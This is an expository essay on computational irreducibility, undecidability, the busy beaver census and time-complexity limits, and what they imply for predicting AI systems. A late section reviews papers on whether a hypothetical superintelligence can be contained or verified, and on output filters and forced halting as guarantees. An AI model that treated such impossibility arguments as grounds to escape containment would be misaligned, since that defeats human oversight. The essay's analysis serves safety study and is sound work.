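# Is complex computation unpredictable by default? The evidence and what it means for AI safety

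## The claim and what it means to predict a computation

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its exact later states. Finding out what it will look like after a million steps takes about as much work as going through all million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the mid-1980s, and he holds that nearly every process whose behaviour looks complex is irreducible. Many people have since adopted some version of his view, and some conclude from it that everyone should presume an advanced AI system is unpredictable until someone shows otherwise.

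The claim that complex computation is unpredictable by default is hard to state precisely because "prediction" can mean different things. If one person means getting the exact value of every bit and another means being right nine times in ten, they can agree about a system and still disagree about whether it is predictable. The phrase "by default" is just as ambiguous.

### Wolfram's claim

People have long suspected that some things are hard to calculate. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram quotes Isaac Newton, who doubted in 1684 that any human mind could find exact and easily calculated laws for the motion of many planets pulling on one another. But according to Wolfram, when scientists couldn't predict something, they nearly always blamed their models or their measurements. They assumed that once they had the right rules, they could work out the consequences with moderate effort.

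In Wolfram's version of the claim, the difficulty lies in deriving the consequences of a system's rules. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) argues that a shortcut succeeds only when the predictor can perform a more sophisticated computation than the system does. Astronomers can predict where a planet will be next year because their mathematics is more sophisticated than the planet's motion. But some systems are universal machines, which can carry out any computation when given the right input. A universal machine can therefore imitate any device built to predict it. If the device could always predict the universal machine faster than it runs, it would also have to predict a copy of itself faster than that copy runs, which is impossible. Wolfram concluded that no general shortcut exists for such a system.

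This argument concerns what a universal machine can do over all its possible inputs. It doesn't establish how common universal machines are, or how often ordinary inputs make them do hard computations. Wolfram guessed that in physics, reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule". He granted that the known ways of building a universal machine from objects such as colliding spheres were arcane, and that hard problems would be rare if they arose only in such constructions, but his thesis was that they are widespread.

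The 2002 book turned the guess into the principle of computational equivalence. In Wolfram's wording, almost all processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as "computations of equivalent sophistication". On this view, they all reach the same maximum level of sophistication. Brains and computers also reach this level but cannot exceed it, so a predictor cannot be more sophisticated than such a process. Wolfram's conclusion, which made the book famous, is that repetitive or nested behaviour (nested means the same pattern recurs at different scales, as in a fractal) always has a shortcut, and in practically all other cases there is none.

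The principle is a conjecture, which Wolfram calls "a bold hypothesis". It goes well beyond the existence of universal machines. Proving that a rule is universal shows only that some input makes it do something sophisticated, whereas Wolfram claims that very simple inputs will usually do so too, provided the result does not look simple. He admits that one family of complex-looking systems has shortcuts, but suspects that such systems are very rare. He also allows that the principle could be wrong. But it is hard to know what would count against it, because he expects almost any statement that mathematicians can readily investigate by proof to be "largely irrelevant" to the true principle. He could dismiss a proof that one complex-looking system has a shortcut as a rare exception, and a more general proof as being about a different principle. The narrower claims that follow from the principle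 are easier to test.

### Cellular automata and the four classes

Wolfram's evidence came mostly from cellular automata, and the simplest kind is worth working through by hand. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule is a list of eight answers. This is the list for Rule 110:

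| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name. Eight answers with two choices each give 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255. Starting from a single black cell, Rule 110 produces 1, then 11, 111, 1101 and 11111, growing to the left. After a few hundred steps, the picture is a tangle of stripes and triangles with structures running through it, which few people would have guessed from the table alone.

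In the early 1980s Wolfram ran many such rules from random starting rows and looked at the pictures. In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), he proposed that the rules fall into four classes. The example rules below for each class come from Tabatabaei Ghomi's *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022).

- Class 1: almost every start leads to the same uniform state, for instance all black (Rule 250). The outcome is known before the run begins.
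- Class 2: the row settles into separate structures that stand still or repeat (Rule 108). A cell's later colour depends only on a limited stretch of the starting row.
- Class 3: the pattern looks random (Rule 90). A cell's later colour depends on more and more of the starting row as time passes.
- Class 4: localized structures form, persist, and sometimes travel and collide (Rule 110).

Wolfram's 1984 paper made a much more modest claim than the later ones. He conjectured that a simple algorithm might find the value of a cell in class 3, given the necessary starting values. Only class 4 seemed to require explicit simulation. Class 4 was also rare. Of 32 rules from one family that he sorted by eye, he put two in class 4 and 16 in class 3. The 1985 paper extended the claim to class 3, most of which Wolfram now "expected" to be irreducible. Within about a year, the claim grew from covering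 a small minority of rules to covering a majority, and the 1985 paper offers no proof of the larger version.

Rule 90 shows why a proof would have been useful, because its patterns can look random and still have a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a random start, the result looks like static. The 1984 paper calls Rule 90 additive, meaning that its patterns can be built up by superposing simpler ones, and a little algebra then gives the shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. Checking those two cells avoids more than a million updates. The shortcut works directly for any power of two, and other numbers of steps take a few such jumps.

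The classes are based on how a rule's patterns look. In 1984 Wolfram placed all 256 elementary rules in classes 1 to 3, but one of them, Rule 110, is now the standard example of class 4. The mathematician Matthew Cook has proved that Rule 110 is a universal machine. *A Note on Culik-Yu Classes* (Sutner, 1989) calls the original classification heuristic and studies a formal version, for which no program can sort every rule into its correct class.

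### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a way to learn what a process will do that takes much less computation than running it. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives an example. A dish starts with one bacterium, every bacterium splits in two once per generation, and none dies. How many are there after 30 generations?

The most literal method is to count the bacteria in the dish, adding one each time a bacterium divides. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>29</sup> = 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 = 1,073,741,823 additions. A shorter method uses the fact that the population doubles each time, and doubles the number 1 thirty times. Someone who knows that the answer is 2<sup>30</sup> can compute it in seven multiplications by repeated squaring. Squaring 2 and doubling the result gives 2<sup>3</sup>, repeating those two steps gives 2<sup>7</sup> and then 2<sup>15</sup>, and a final squaring gives 2<sup>30</sup>. All three methods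 give 1,073,741,824 bacteria.

By 300 generations, the literal method takes more additions than there are atoms in the observable universe, while doubling takes 300 steps and repeated squaring takes 11.

Doubling saves work by ignoring the individual bacteria, though it still passes through every generation. Repeated squaring also skips generations, going from the fifteenth straight to the thirtieth without computing the totals in between. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that doubling would be a huge improvement on counting even if no formula gave the answer directly. This matters because people often equate having a shortcut with having such a formula.

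Both methods are also fast because they predict only the number of bacteria, not where each one sits in the dish. Much successful science leaves out detail in this way. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives the example of a gas planet, whose orbit Kepler's laws describe well without mentioning its molecules. The paper also notes that Wolfram's book contains no exact formal definition of irreducibility and, in particular, does not specify how much less work a shortcut must take.

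### Four grades of prediction

What a person wants to know about a process can be any of several things, and a process may allow one and refuse another.

The most demanding prediction is usually of the exact state, such as where both hands of a working clock will stand at noon next Tuesday. Other predictions are of a coarse feature, a property that leaves out most of the detail. A cook knows that a pan of water will boil in about five minutes but not where the first bubble will form. A long-run frequency is how often something happens, regardless of when. A casino owner can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but she knows very well what share of a million spins will land on red. Some predictions are guarantees that something never happens, such as that a chess bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one.

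Someone who can compute the exact state at every future time can also make the other kinds of prediction. Otherwise, the kinds have no fixed order of difficulty. The guarantee that a bishop stays on its starting color takes one line to prove, although nobody can predict the game. A casino owner knows the frequencies very well but has no guarantee that red won't come up twenty times in a row tonight. Evidence about what usually happens doesn't provide a guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover every case, including the rare ones.

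Rule 110 illustrates the same point, and it is the kind of system that Wolfram's claim is about. It is a universal machine, and no general shortcut to its exact states exists. But its table maps both 100 and 000 to 0, so a white cell with a white right-hand neighbour stays white at the next step, whatever is on its left. These two entries therefore guarantee that if every cell to the right of some point starts white, all of them stay white forever.

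Even within one grade, prediction comes in degrees. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. To compute it, you start with the probability the forecaster gave each outcome and subtract 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. You then square the differences, add them up for each day, and average the daily totals. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. If two forecasters both predict rain on the same six of ten rainy days and no rain on the other four, the one who always claims 60% confidence scores 0.48 and the one who always claims 90% scores 0.66. The second does worse because she overstated what she knew. Other scores could reward precision, or how far ahead the forecast reaches.

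Wolfram's claim is mainly about exact states. He concedes at the end of the 1985 paper that simpler computations may still answer some questions about irreducible systems. This is a large concession, because most of the questions people have about complicated things aren't about their exact state.

### Three obstacles

People call a process unpredictable for at least three different reasons, and the cures for them differ.

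Chaos makes a process hard to predict when its starting state isn't known exactly. Suppose you take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop anything before the decimal point, and repeat. There is a shortcut to the result after n steps, which is to multiply the starting number by 2<sup>n</sup> and drop the whole-number part. But every step also doubles any error in the starting number, so after 30 steps the error has grown by a factor of about a billion. Better measurement helps, but each extra step of prediction requires another binary digit of accuracy. Wolfram distinguishes chaos from irreducibility, which, as he defines it, would remain even for someone who knew the rules and the starting state completely.

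A question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every input. The 1985 paper asks whether a pattern in a cellular automaton will grow forever or eventually die out. We can run the automaton for a thousand steps to see whether the pattern has died by then. If it hasn't, we can run it for a million, but for a universal automaton no fixed number of steps is enough to conclude that the pattern will never die out, even if we know the starting state exactly. Asking about fewer patterns helps, because the fate of many particular patterns is easy to prove.

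In computer science, a question can be decidable but still complex, meaning that no fast method answers it. Joining the row of cells into a ring of 100 makes the question about the pattern's fate decidable, because the ring has only 2<sup>100</sup> possible states and must eventually repeat one. Running the ring until it repeats would answer the question, but could take up to 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. For universal automata on a ring, Wolfram gives reasons to think that no method is fast for all starting patterns as the ring gets larger. An approximate answer, or an exact answer for the patterns people actually encounter, may still be quick to compute.

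The three can occur together or separately. The doubling example is chaotic but has a trivial formula. Every question about the fate of an automaton on a ring of 100 cells is decidable, but some may take a great deal of computation to answer. An argument that moves from the weather to Turing's theorems has switched from chaos to undecidability.

### Three readings of "default"

A default is what one should expect of a process before having specific evidence about it. People who say that computation is unpredictable by default may be making any of three claims.

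One is the claim that most programs have no shortcut. Whether it is true depends on which programs are counted. The 1984 paper gives the share of rules in each class for several families of two-colour automata whose rules depend only on the number of black cells nearby. When "nearby" covers only a cell's immediate neighbours, Wolfram puts three quarters of the rules in the two easily predicted classes. When it extends three cells to each side, about four fifths fall in classes 3 and 4. Neither family represents "most programs" better than the other. Wolfram also classified the rules by how their patterns look, and Rule 90 shows that a pattern can look random and still have a shortcut.

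Another is a claim about what we should expect of a particular process before examining it. Counting programs would settle this if the process had been drawn at random from the programs counted, but the processes people ask about rarely are. Wolfram himself notes that engineers tend to choose rules whose behaviour they can readily predict, and he thinks natural selection does something similar. A person who opens an unfamiliar spreadsheet is right to expect it to behave predictably, even if nearly all possible programs do not. Whether a trained AI system is more like the spreadsheet or a randomly chosen rule depends on how people made it.

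The remaining claim is about the burden of proof. "Unpredictable until proven otherwise" may simply mean that whoever says a system is predictable has to produce the evidence, and loses the argument if there is none. Such a rule is not a claim about how many systems are predictable. A criminal court presumes that the defendant is innocent, and would do so even if a survey showed that most defendants were guilty, because convicting an innocent person is so much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Regulators require a drug company to show that a new drug is safe, and they need not believe that most new drugs are poisonous. The justification for such a rule is mainly how harmful each kind of mistake is and who is in a position to gather the evidence. A theorem about cellular automata doesn't establish either of these. Likewise, refuting Wolfram's conjecture would not show that the makers of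 a dangerous system have no obligation to explain it.

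## What no program can decide about every program

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether one does, and nobody knows. A program that could read any other program and report whether it ever stops would settle this question and many others. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no such program can exist.

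### The halting problem

The proof shows that every candidate for the job gets at least one case wrong.

1. Suppose somebody has written a program H that does the job. H takes the text of a program P and an input x. It always finishes, and it prints "stops" if P would stop on x and "runs forever" if P would not.
2. The text of a program is a string of characters, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. A word counter can count the words in its own source code.
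3. Use H to write a new program D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H prints "stops" for this case, D loops forever and H was wrong. If H prints "runs forever", D stops and H was wrong again.

H was supposed to be right about every program, so H can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so a cleverer design or a faster computer wouldn't help.

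Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever. The same was true of the automaton patterns that may or may not die out. There is no general way to guarantee that something never happens.

D is also tailored to H, and a different checker could be right about it. For any single program and input, either a one-line program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the correct answer, though we may not know which. "Undecidable" in this sense therefore describes an infinite family of questions rather than any single question.

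### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that extends the result from stopping to other properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property.

If we had a checker that could tell whether any given program ever prints the letter X, we could use it to find out whether a program P stops on an input x. We would write a new program Q that runs P on x with the printing switched off and then prints an X. Q prints an X if P stops on x, and otherwise never does, so giving Q's text to the checker would tell us whether P stops. Since no program can answer that in every case, no such checker exists.

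The argument works with any behaviour in place of the letter X at the end of Q, as long as a program that does nothing lacks the property being checked. If a program that does nothing has the property, the argument works for the opposite property instead. That rules out a checker for the original property too, because reversing its answers would give a checker for the opposite one.

Rice's theorem covers questions such as whether two programs always give the same result. It doesn't cover how long a program's text is, or what a program does in its first thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running it that far.

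### Computers that don't look like computers

The theorems apply to any system that can imitate an arbitrary computer, including some that look nothing like one. Rule 110 is the best-known example. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, note that Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal applies to a row with infinitely many cells.

Cook's proof, published in 2004, uses the localized structures that travel and collide in Rule 110's patterns. He arranged streams of them so that their collisions carry out a simple scheme for rewriting strings of 0s and 1s. The scheme removes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the next entry from a repeating list to the end. Schemes of this kind can imitate any computer, so every program has a starting row from which Rule 110 carries it out. It is therefore undecidable whether a given pattern will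 ever appear in the row. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that finding the right starting row is possible in principle but extremely hard.

Even rules that are trivial by themselves can be universal in combination. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) combines the elementary rules 36, 37 and 5. Each rule alone ends in a frozen or oscillating pattern, and each treats left and right alike, which Rule 110 does not. Noronha assigns the rules to the cells in rotation, so the first cell follows Rule 36, the second Rule 37, the third Rule 5, and then the sequence repeats. A block of three cells stands for one cell of Rule 110, with 100 for white and 000 for black. Three steps of the combined system then equal one step of Rule 110.

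For example, if every block is 000, the blocks become 011, then 100, then 100 again. The block 100 is the code for white, and Rule 110 also turns a black cell with two black neighbours white. There are only eight such cases, so a reader can check the whole claim by hand. The mixture can therefore run any program that Rule 110 can, using three times as many cells and steps. Noronha also ran simulations from random starting rows. In rows of length 256 or more, between 91% and 100% of the runs settled into imitating Rule 110.

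The physicist Cristopher Moore brought undecidability into mechanics in 1990. He started from something like the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, which moves the number's binary digits one place to the left. Moore's systems, called generalized shifts, act on a string of digits that is infinite in both directions. At each step, the system rewrites a few digits around a marked place and then moves the whole string left or right, depending on what those digits were. Such a system works like a computer whose memory tape slides past a fixed reading head, and it can do whatever any computer can.

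The digits on each side of the mark form a number, and the two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square. Moore showed that a particle moving in three dimensions could follow an equivalent motion. Whether such a particle ever enters a given region is undecidable, even if we know exactly where it starts. But the construction stores unlimited memory in the digits of the particle's position, so it needs unlimited precision, and noise removes the undecidability.

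### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program. As Tabatabaei Ghomi points out, the halting problem still allows many methods that each predict correctly for a broad class of programs. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) wrongly infers from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". Compilers, for example, which translate source code into processor instructions, routinely work out parts of a calculation in advance and store the answer.

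A universal program, which can run any code people type into it, is a harder case. A question about all its inputs is a question about all programs, and no method answers it for every input. A method may still answer it for most of the inputs people actually type.

The theorems also assume unlimited time and memory. A real computer has limited memory, so whether it stops is decidable, for the same reason as with the ring of cells. This helps little in practice, because even a tiny memory of a million bits has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states. A time limit helps more. *Free Agency and Determinism* describes an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who modelled decision-makers as computer programs. No program can predict what every decision-maker will decide, but a program can do so if they all have to decide within a fixed time.

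Programmers also don't have to write arbitrary programs. In a programming language where every loop has a fixed number of repetitions, every program stops. Programmers can also write a program together with a proof that it does what it should. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of such programs, which read the instructions of a small computing machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". An online group of volunteers wrote them in Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs), and proved that the first two answers are always correct. The programs and proofs take up nearly 38,000 lines, but a reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121 lines that state the result.

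These programs do not contradict Turing, because they may return "unknown". His theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always gives a definite answer. A checker that sometimes gives up can still be right whenever it does answer, and its usefulness depends on how often it gives up.

### The busy beaver census

The volunteers' project gives an unusually exact answer to that for very small machines. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó posed the busy beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines, a simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a few internal states. For each state and symbol, an instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. In the busy beaver problem, every machine with n states starts on a tape full of 0s. Some machines run forever.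 Among those that stop, the longest run takes S(n) steps.

A program that could compute S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines, because a machine with n states that is still running after S(n) steps will never stop. So no program can compute S(n) for every n. People can still try to find S(n) for a particular n, and experts have been too pessimistic about this. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later proved that S(4) is 107, and predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. The volunteers completed that proof in 2024.

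There are 16.7 trillion ways to write out a five-state machine. Most of these differ only in the names of the states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. The volunteers' program therefore started with a machine that had no instructions, ran it until it needed one, tried every possible choice, and carried on in the same way with each of the results. This left 181,385,789 machines, and Blanchard and colleagues report how the proof settled each of them:

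| Method | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine for a while and look for a halt or a loop | 175,373,810 | 96.7% |
| Find a closed set of configurations, by the most productive method | 6,005,142 | 3.3% |
| Find a closed set, by three other general methods | 6,617 | 0.004% |
| Run the machine until it halts, for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Reduce the machine to one with a known proof | 24 | 0.00001% |
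| Write an individual proof | 13 | 0.000007% |

A configuration is the machine's state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head at one moment. A set of configurations is closed if it includes the starting configuration, no step leads out of it, and the machine doesn't halt in any of its configurations. A machine with such a set never halts, because every step keeps it inside the set. In the same way, a chess bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one. The volunteers had to find a suitable set for each of six million machines.

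Only about one machine in 14 million needed its own proof. Some of these proofs were very hard. One machine, which the volunteers call Skelet #1, runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it enters a loop, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In the end, every five-state machine was resolved, and about 133 million of them were proved never to halt.

The enumeration of six-state machines has about 33 billion entries, and about 1,214 of them were still unsettled in 2025, after some 2,000 individual proofs. One obstacle is how long a machine can run before it halts. The longest-running six-state machine found so far takes more steps to halt than the value of a tower of exponents 2<sup>2<sup>2</sup></sup>… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody can run such a machine to its end, and another unsettled machine might run even longer.

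The other obstacle is that some machines pose hard mathematical problems. A six-state machine called Antihydra computes a sequence that starts at 8. If a number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2, and if it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If the numbers behave like coin tosses, the probability that this ever happens is about 10<sup>−224,394,395</sup>. Antihydra very probably runs forever, but nobody has been able to prove it. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously hard. Volunteers have found about a dozen other six-state machines that look as difficult.

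The problems get harder with more states. A machine with 25 states can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. One with 748 states can search for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, this machine will never halt, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that this can't be proved from them. So there are particular programs whose behaviour can't be settled using the usual axioms. But people designed that machine to have this property, and the census found nothing like it among the five-state machines.

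### Almost all programs

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, study Turing machines whose tape has a left end. The head starts there, and the computation breaks off if the head moves off the tape. Their proof, first published in 2006, shows that a simple program can determine whether the machine halts for a share of all n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

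The reason, a little disappointingly, is that nearly every machine with a huge number of states falls off the end of its tape before it uses any state twice. The first few instructions of a randomly chosen large machine will almost certainly take it to states it has never been in before, and each new instruction is equally likely to move the head left or right. So at first the head moves as if someone were tossing a coin to choose its direction. The mathematician George Pólya showed in 1921 that such a walk will reach the end of the tape with probability 1. Running the machine for n steps is enough to see it fall off.

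*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem almost decidable if some program can recognize a set containing nearly all the cases and answer all of those correctly. Whether the halting problem qualifies in the sense that Hamkins and Miasnikov use may depend on the machine's tape. Their proof relies on the machine falling off the end of the tape, so it fails if the tape is infinite in both directions. For every version of the machine, they can show only a much weaker result, that about 13.5% of large machines never halt because they contain no instruction to halt. They admit that this dependence on the model is unsatisfactory.

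They also compare it to counting C++ programs. If every string of characters counts as a program, almost all programs contain errors that prevent them from running, so predicting what they do is trivial. This is a good reason to distrust any argument that starts from what most programs do, whether it concludes that programs are predictable or unpredictable.

### Harmful and aligned AI systems

Several researchers have applied these theorems to AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) considers a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Its proof has the same form as the one about the letter X, but the program it constructs ends by harming people. A checker that could tell for every program and input whether running it would harm humans could also solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. The researchers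 then assume that a superintelligence, like a universal machine, could run any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let it act.

This depends on a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop the machine when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. The second requirement makes the task impossible. A guard that blocked every action it couldn't prove harmless wouldn't contradict any theorem, but it would also block many harmless actions, perhaps so many that the machine would be useless.

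Alfonseca and colleagues discuss restricting programs and inputs so that engineers can verify them, as they do for train scheduling. They reject this for a superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change must take the state of the world as input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what useful machines need, and it doesn't follow from computability theory. They also cite the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment would be in practice, and mention about 40 five-state machines that nobody had been able to prove would run forever. The volunteers have since settled every five-state machine, though one could now make the same point with six-state machines.

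Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey several dozen impossibility results. They treat the impossibility of containing or verifying AI systems in general as a consequence of Rice's theorem, and list separately Yampolskiy's own argument that people cannot consistently predict a smarter system's actions. They conclude that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety, although probabilistic guarantees are possible. Rice's theorem does not show this, since the busy beaver proof includes 133 million guarantees that a particular program will never do a particular thing. A better reason, which they also give, is that AI systems act in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. A proof is about a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, and if the model is wrong, the guarantee may be worthless.

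Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned. They call a system aligned if all its outputs pass a given test, the judge function. They argue that designers can start with components that provably have the desired property, rather than with an arbitrary system, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system they build this way will have the property too.

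For example, a neural network that should output a probability might output 1.3. If the designer adds a final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the output will always be in the right range, whatever happens inside the network. Similarly, the judge function can check each output before release, and the system can replace any output that fails with a stock answer that is certain to pass.

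This guarantees only that the outputs pass the test. Somebody still has to write a test that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. The ways of combining components also need proofs, because a system made of predictable parts is not automatically predictable. Noronha's three rules are all easy to predict, but arranging them in a row produces a universal computer.

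Melo and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents. A language model that produces a single reply of limited length always stops. But an agent may call the model repeatedly until it finishes a task, and nothing ensures that it will finish. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

They concede that forcing a system to stop makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned. If a network always stops and its inputs are L bits long, one could run it on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and apply the judge function to every output. An input of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, so there would be about 10<sup>301</sup> inputs to check.

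## How much time a prediction must take

A computer that has 10<sup>301</sup> inputs to check may be certain to finish eventually, but not soon enough to help. Complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with the size of the input, is therefore closer to Wolfram's claim than Turing's theorem is. Proving that a process has no shortcut requires showing that every possible program for predicting it is slow, including programs nobody has thought of yet. Mathematicians can do this for problems constructed for the purpose, but for few problems that arise in practice.

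### The time hierarchy theorem

Computers can solve more problems if they have more time. This is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) give the example of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in about n² log² n steps, where n is the length of the input, but that no program can answer in about n² steps.

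The proof takes Turing's argument and adds a clock.

1. Write a program D that takes the text of a program P and runs P on that same text, counting the steps.
2. If P answers within n² steps, D gives the opposite answer. If the time runs out, D stops and answers "no".
3. D needs somewhat more than n² steps, because it has to look up P's instructions and keep count.
4. Suppose some program always gave the same answers as D and never took more than n² steps. Give its text to D. The program finishes in time, so D gives the opposite answer, and the two disagree after all.

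Unlike the program in Turing's proof, this D always stops, so anyone can get its answers by running it, but no method can get all of them much faster than that.

Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to quantify Wolfram's argument that a universal machine has no general shortcut. A good universal machine can run any program with a slowdown of only about log n. For some problems, there is a program that takes barely more than n² log n steps, but no program that takes only n². The universal machine can solve such a problem in barely more than n² log² n steps by running that program. A predictor that always got the universal machine's answers more than log² n times faster would solve the problem in n² steps, which is impossible. For an input of a million symbols, log n is about 20, so no predictor can always be more than about 400 times faster, ignoring constants.

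This limit applies to a predictor that has to handle every input, and the hard inputs in the proof are the predictors' own programs. It also doesn't rule out speedups by a constant factor. A Turing machine can run many times faster if it treats long blocks of symbols as single symbols, so "no shortcut" can only mean that the work of predicting grows at the same rate as the work of running the computation. Any single question has a trivial program that prints the right answer, so a claim that there is no shortcut only makes sense for an infinite series of questions, such as the state of an automaton after n steps for every n.

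### A formal definition of irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye also supply the formal definition that Wolfram's book lacks. People who call a process irreducible usually mean both that there is no faster way to reach the nth state and that there is no way to reach it without passing through the earlier states. The second idea is harder to define, because a program might pass through slightly different states and correct the difference at the end, and nobody would call that a shortcut.

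Under this definition, a cellular automaton is irreducible if every program that computes the nth row for every n follows approximately the same path as the simulator, which is the fastest program that writes down every row in order from the first to the nth. A program follows approximately the same path if it produces, in order, data for each row from which a fixed procedure can recover that row in much less time than the simulator spends on an average row.

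Therefore, no program can be more than a constant factor faster than the simulator. We can modify any program that computes the nth row to pause and recover each earlier row as it goes. The pauses add very little time, and the modified program writes down every row in order, so it can't be faster than the simulator. The original program can't be much faster either.

The definition seems too strict for the automata it is about. Row n can have 2n + 1 cells, and the simulator spends about one step on each cell, so the recovery procedure has to finish before it could visit them all. A program that stored each row with black and white swapped would fail the test, although it takes no shortcut. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) revised the definition to make it more robust. He also restricted it to functions that have a fastest program, because mathematicians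 have constructed problems for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one.

Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that such definitions only concern what happens as n grows without limit. They don't establish which program is faster for a given n. In his bacteria example, a doubling program that does extra work in each generation can be slower than one-by-one counting for the first ten generations.

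The larger gap is that the theorem applies only if a computation is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list some candidates, including the factorials, the nth prime number, Rule 30 and Rule 110, but leave proving that any of them is irreducible as an open problem. Another of their candidates, the powers of 2 in decimal notation, looks like a poor one, because a program can reach them by squaring, which skips most of the earlier values. Zwirn made this point about the powers of 3 two years later.

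### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Running an elementary automaton for a million steps from one black cell takes up to about a trillion cell updates, but 20 comparisons are enough to find the colour of any one cell in the last row of Rule 90.

Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous step. If black counts as 1 and white as 0, this is the same as the neighbours having an odd sum. Each number inside Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it, so the pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black and the even numbers in white. After n steps, the triangle's entries occupy every second cell, giving n + 1 places, numbered 0 to n from the left. By a theorem that Édouard Lucas proved in the 1870s, place k is black exactly when the binary form of n has a 1 everywhere that k's does.

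For example, 5 is 101 in binary. The numbers that have 1s only where 101 does are 000, 001, 100 and 101, so after five steps places 0, 1, 4 and 5 are black, and places 2 and 3 are white. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, which is why there are 20 comparisons. Seven of those digits are 1s, so the row after 1,000,000 steps has exactly 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 black cells, though it is two million cells wide.

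Nobody knows such a method for Rule 110, and there is some evidence that none exists. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given cell will be black after t steps from a given starting row. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Predicting Rule 110 is in P because a program can run the rule. It is P-complete because a computer can also translate every other problem in P into a question about Rule 110, and can easily do the translation in parallel. Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal hadn't established this, because his method of running a program on Rule 110 could take exponentially longer than the program itself.

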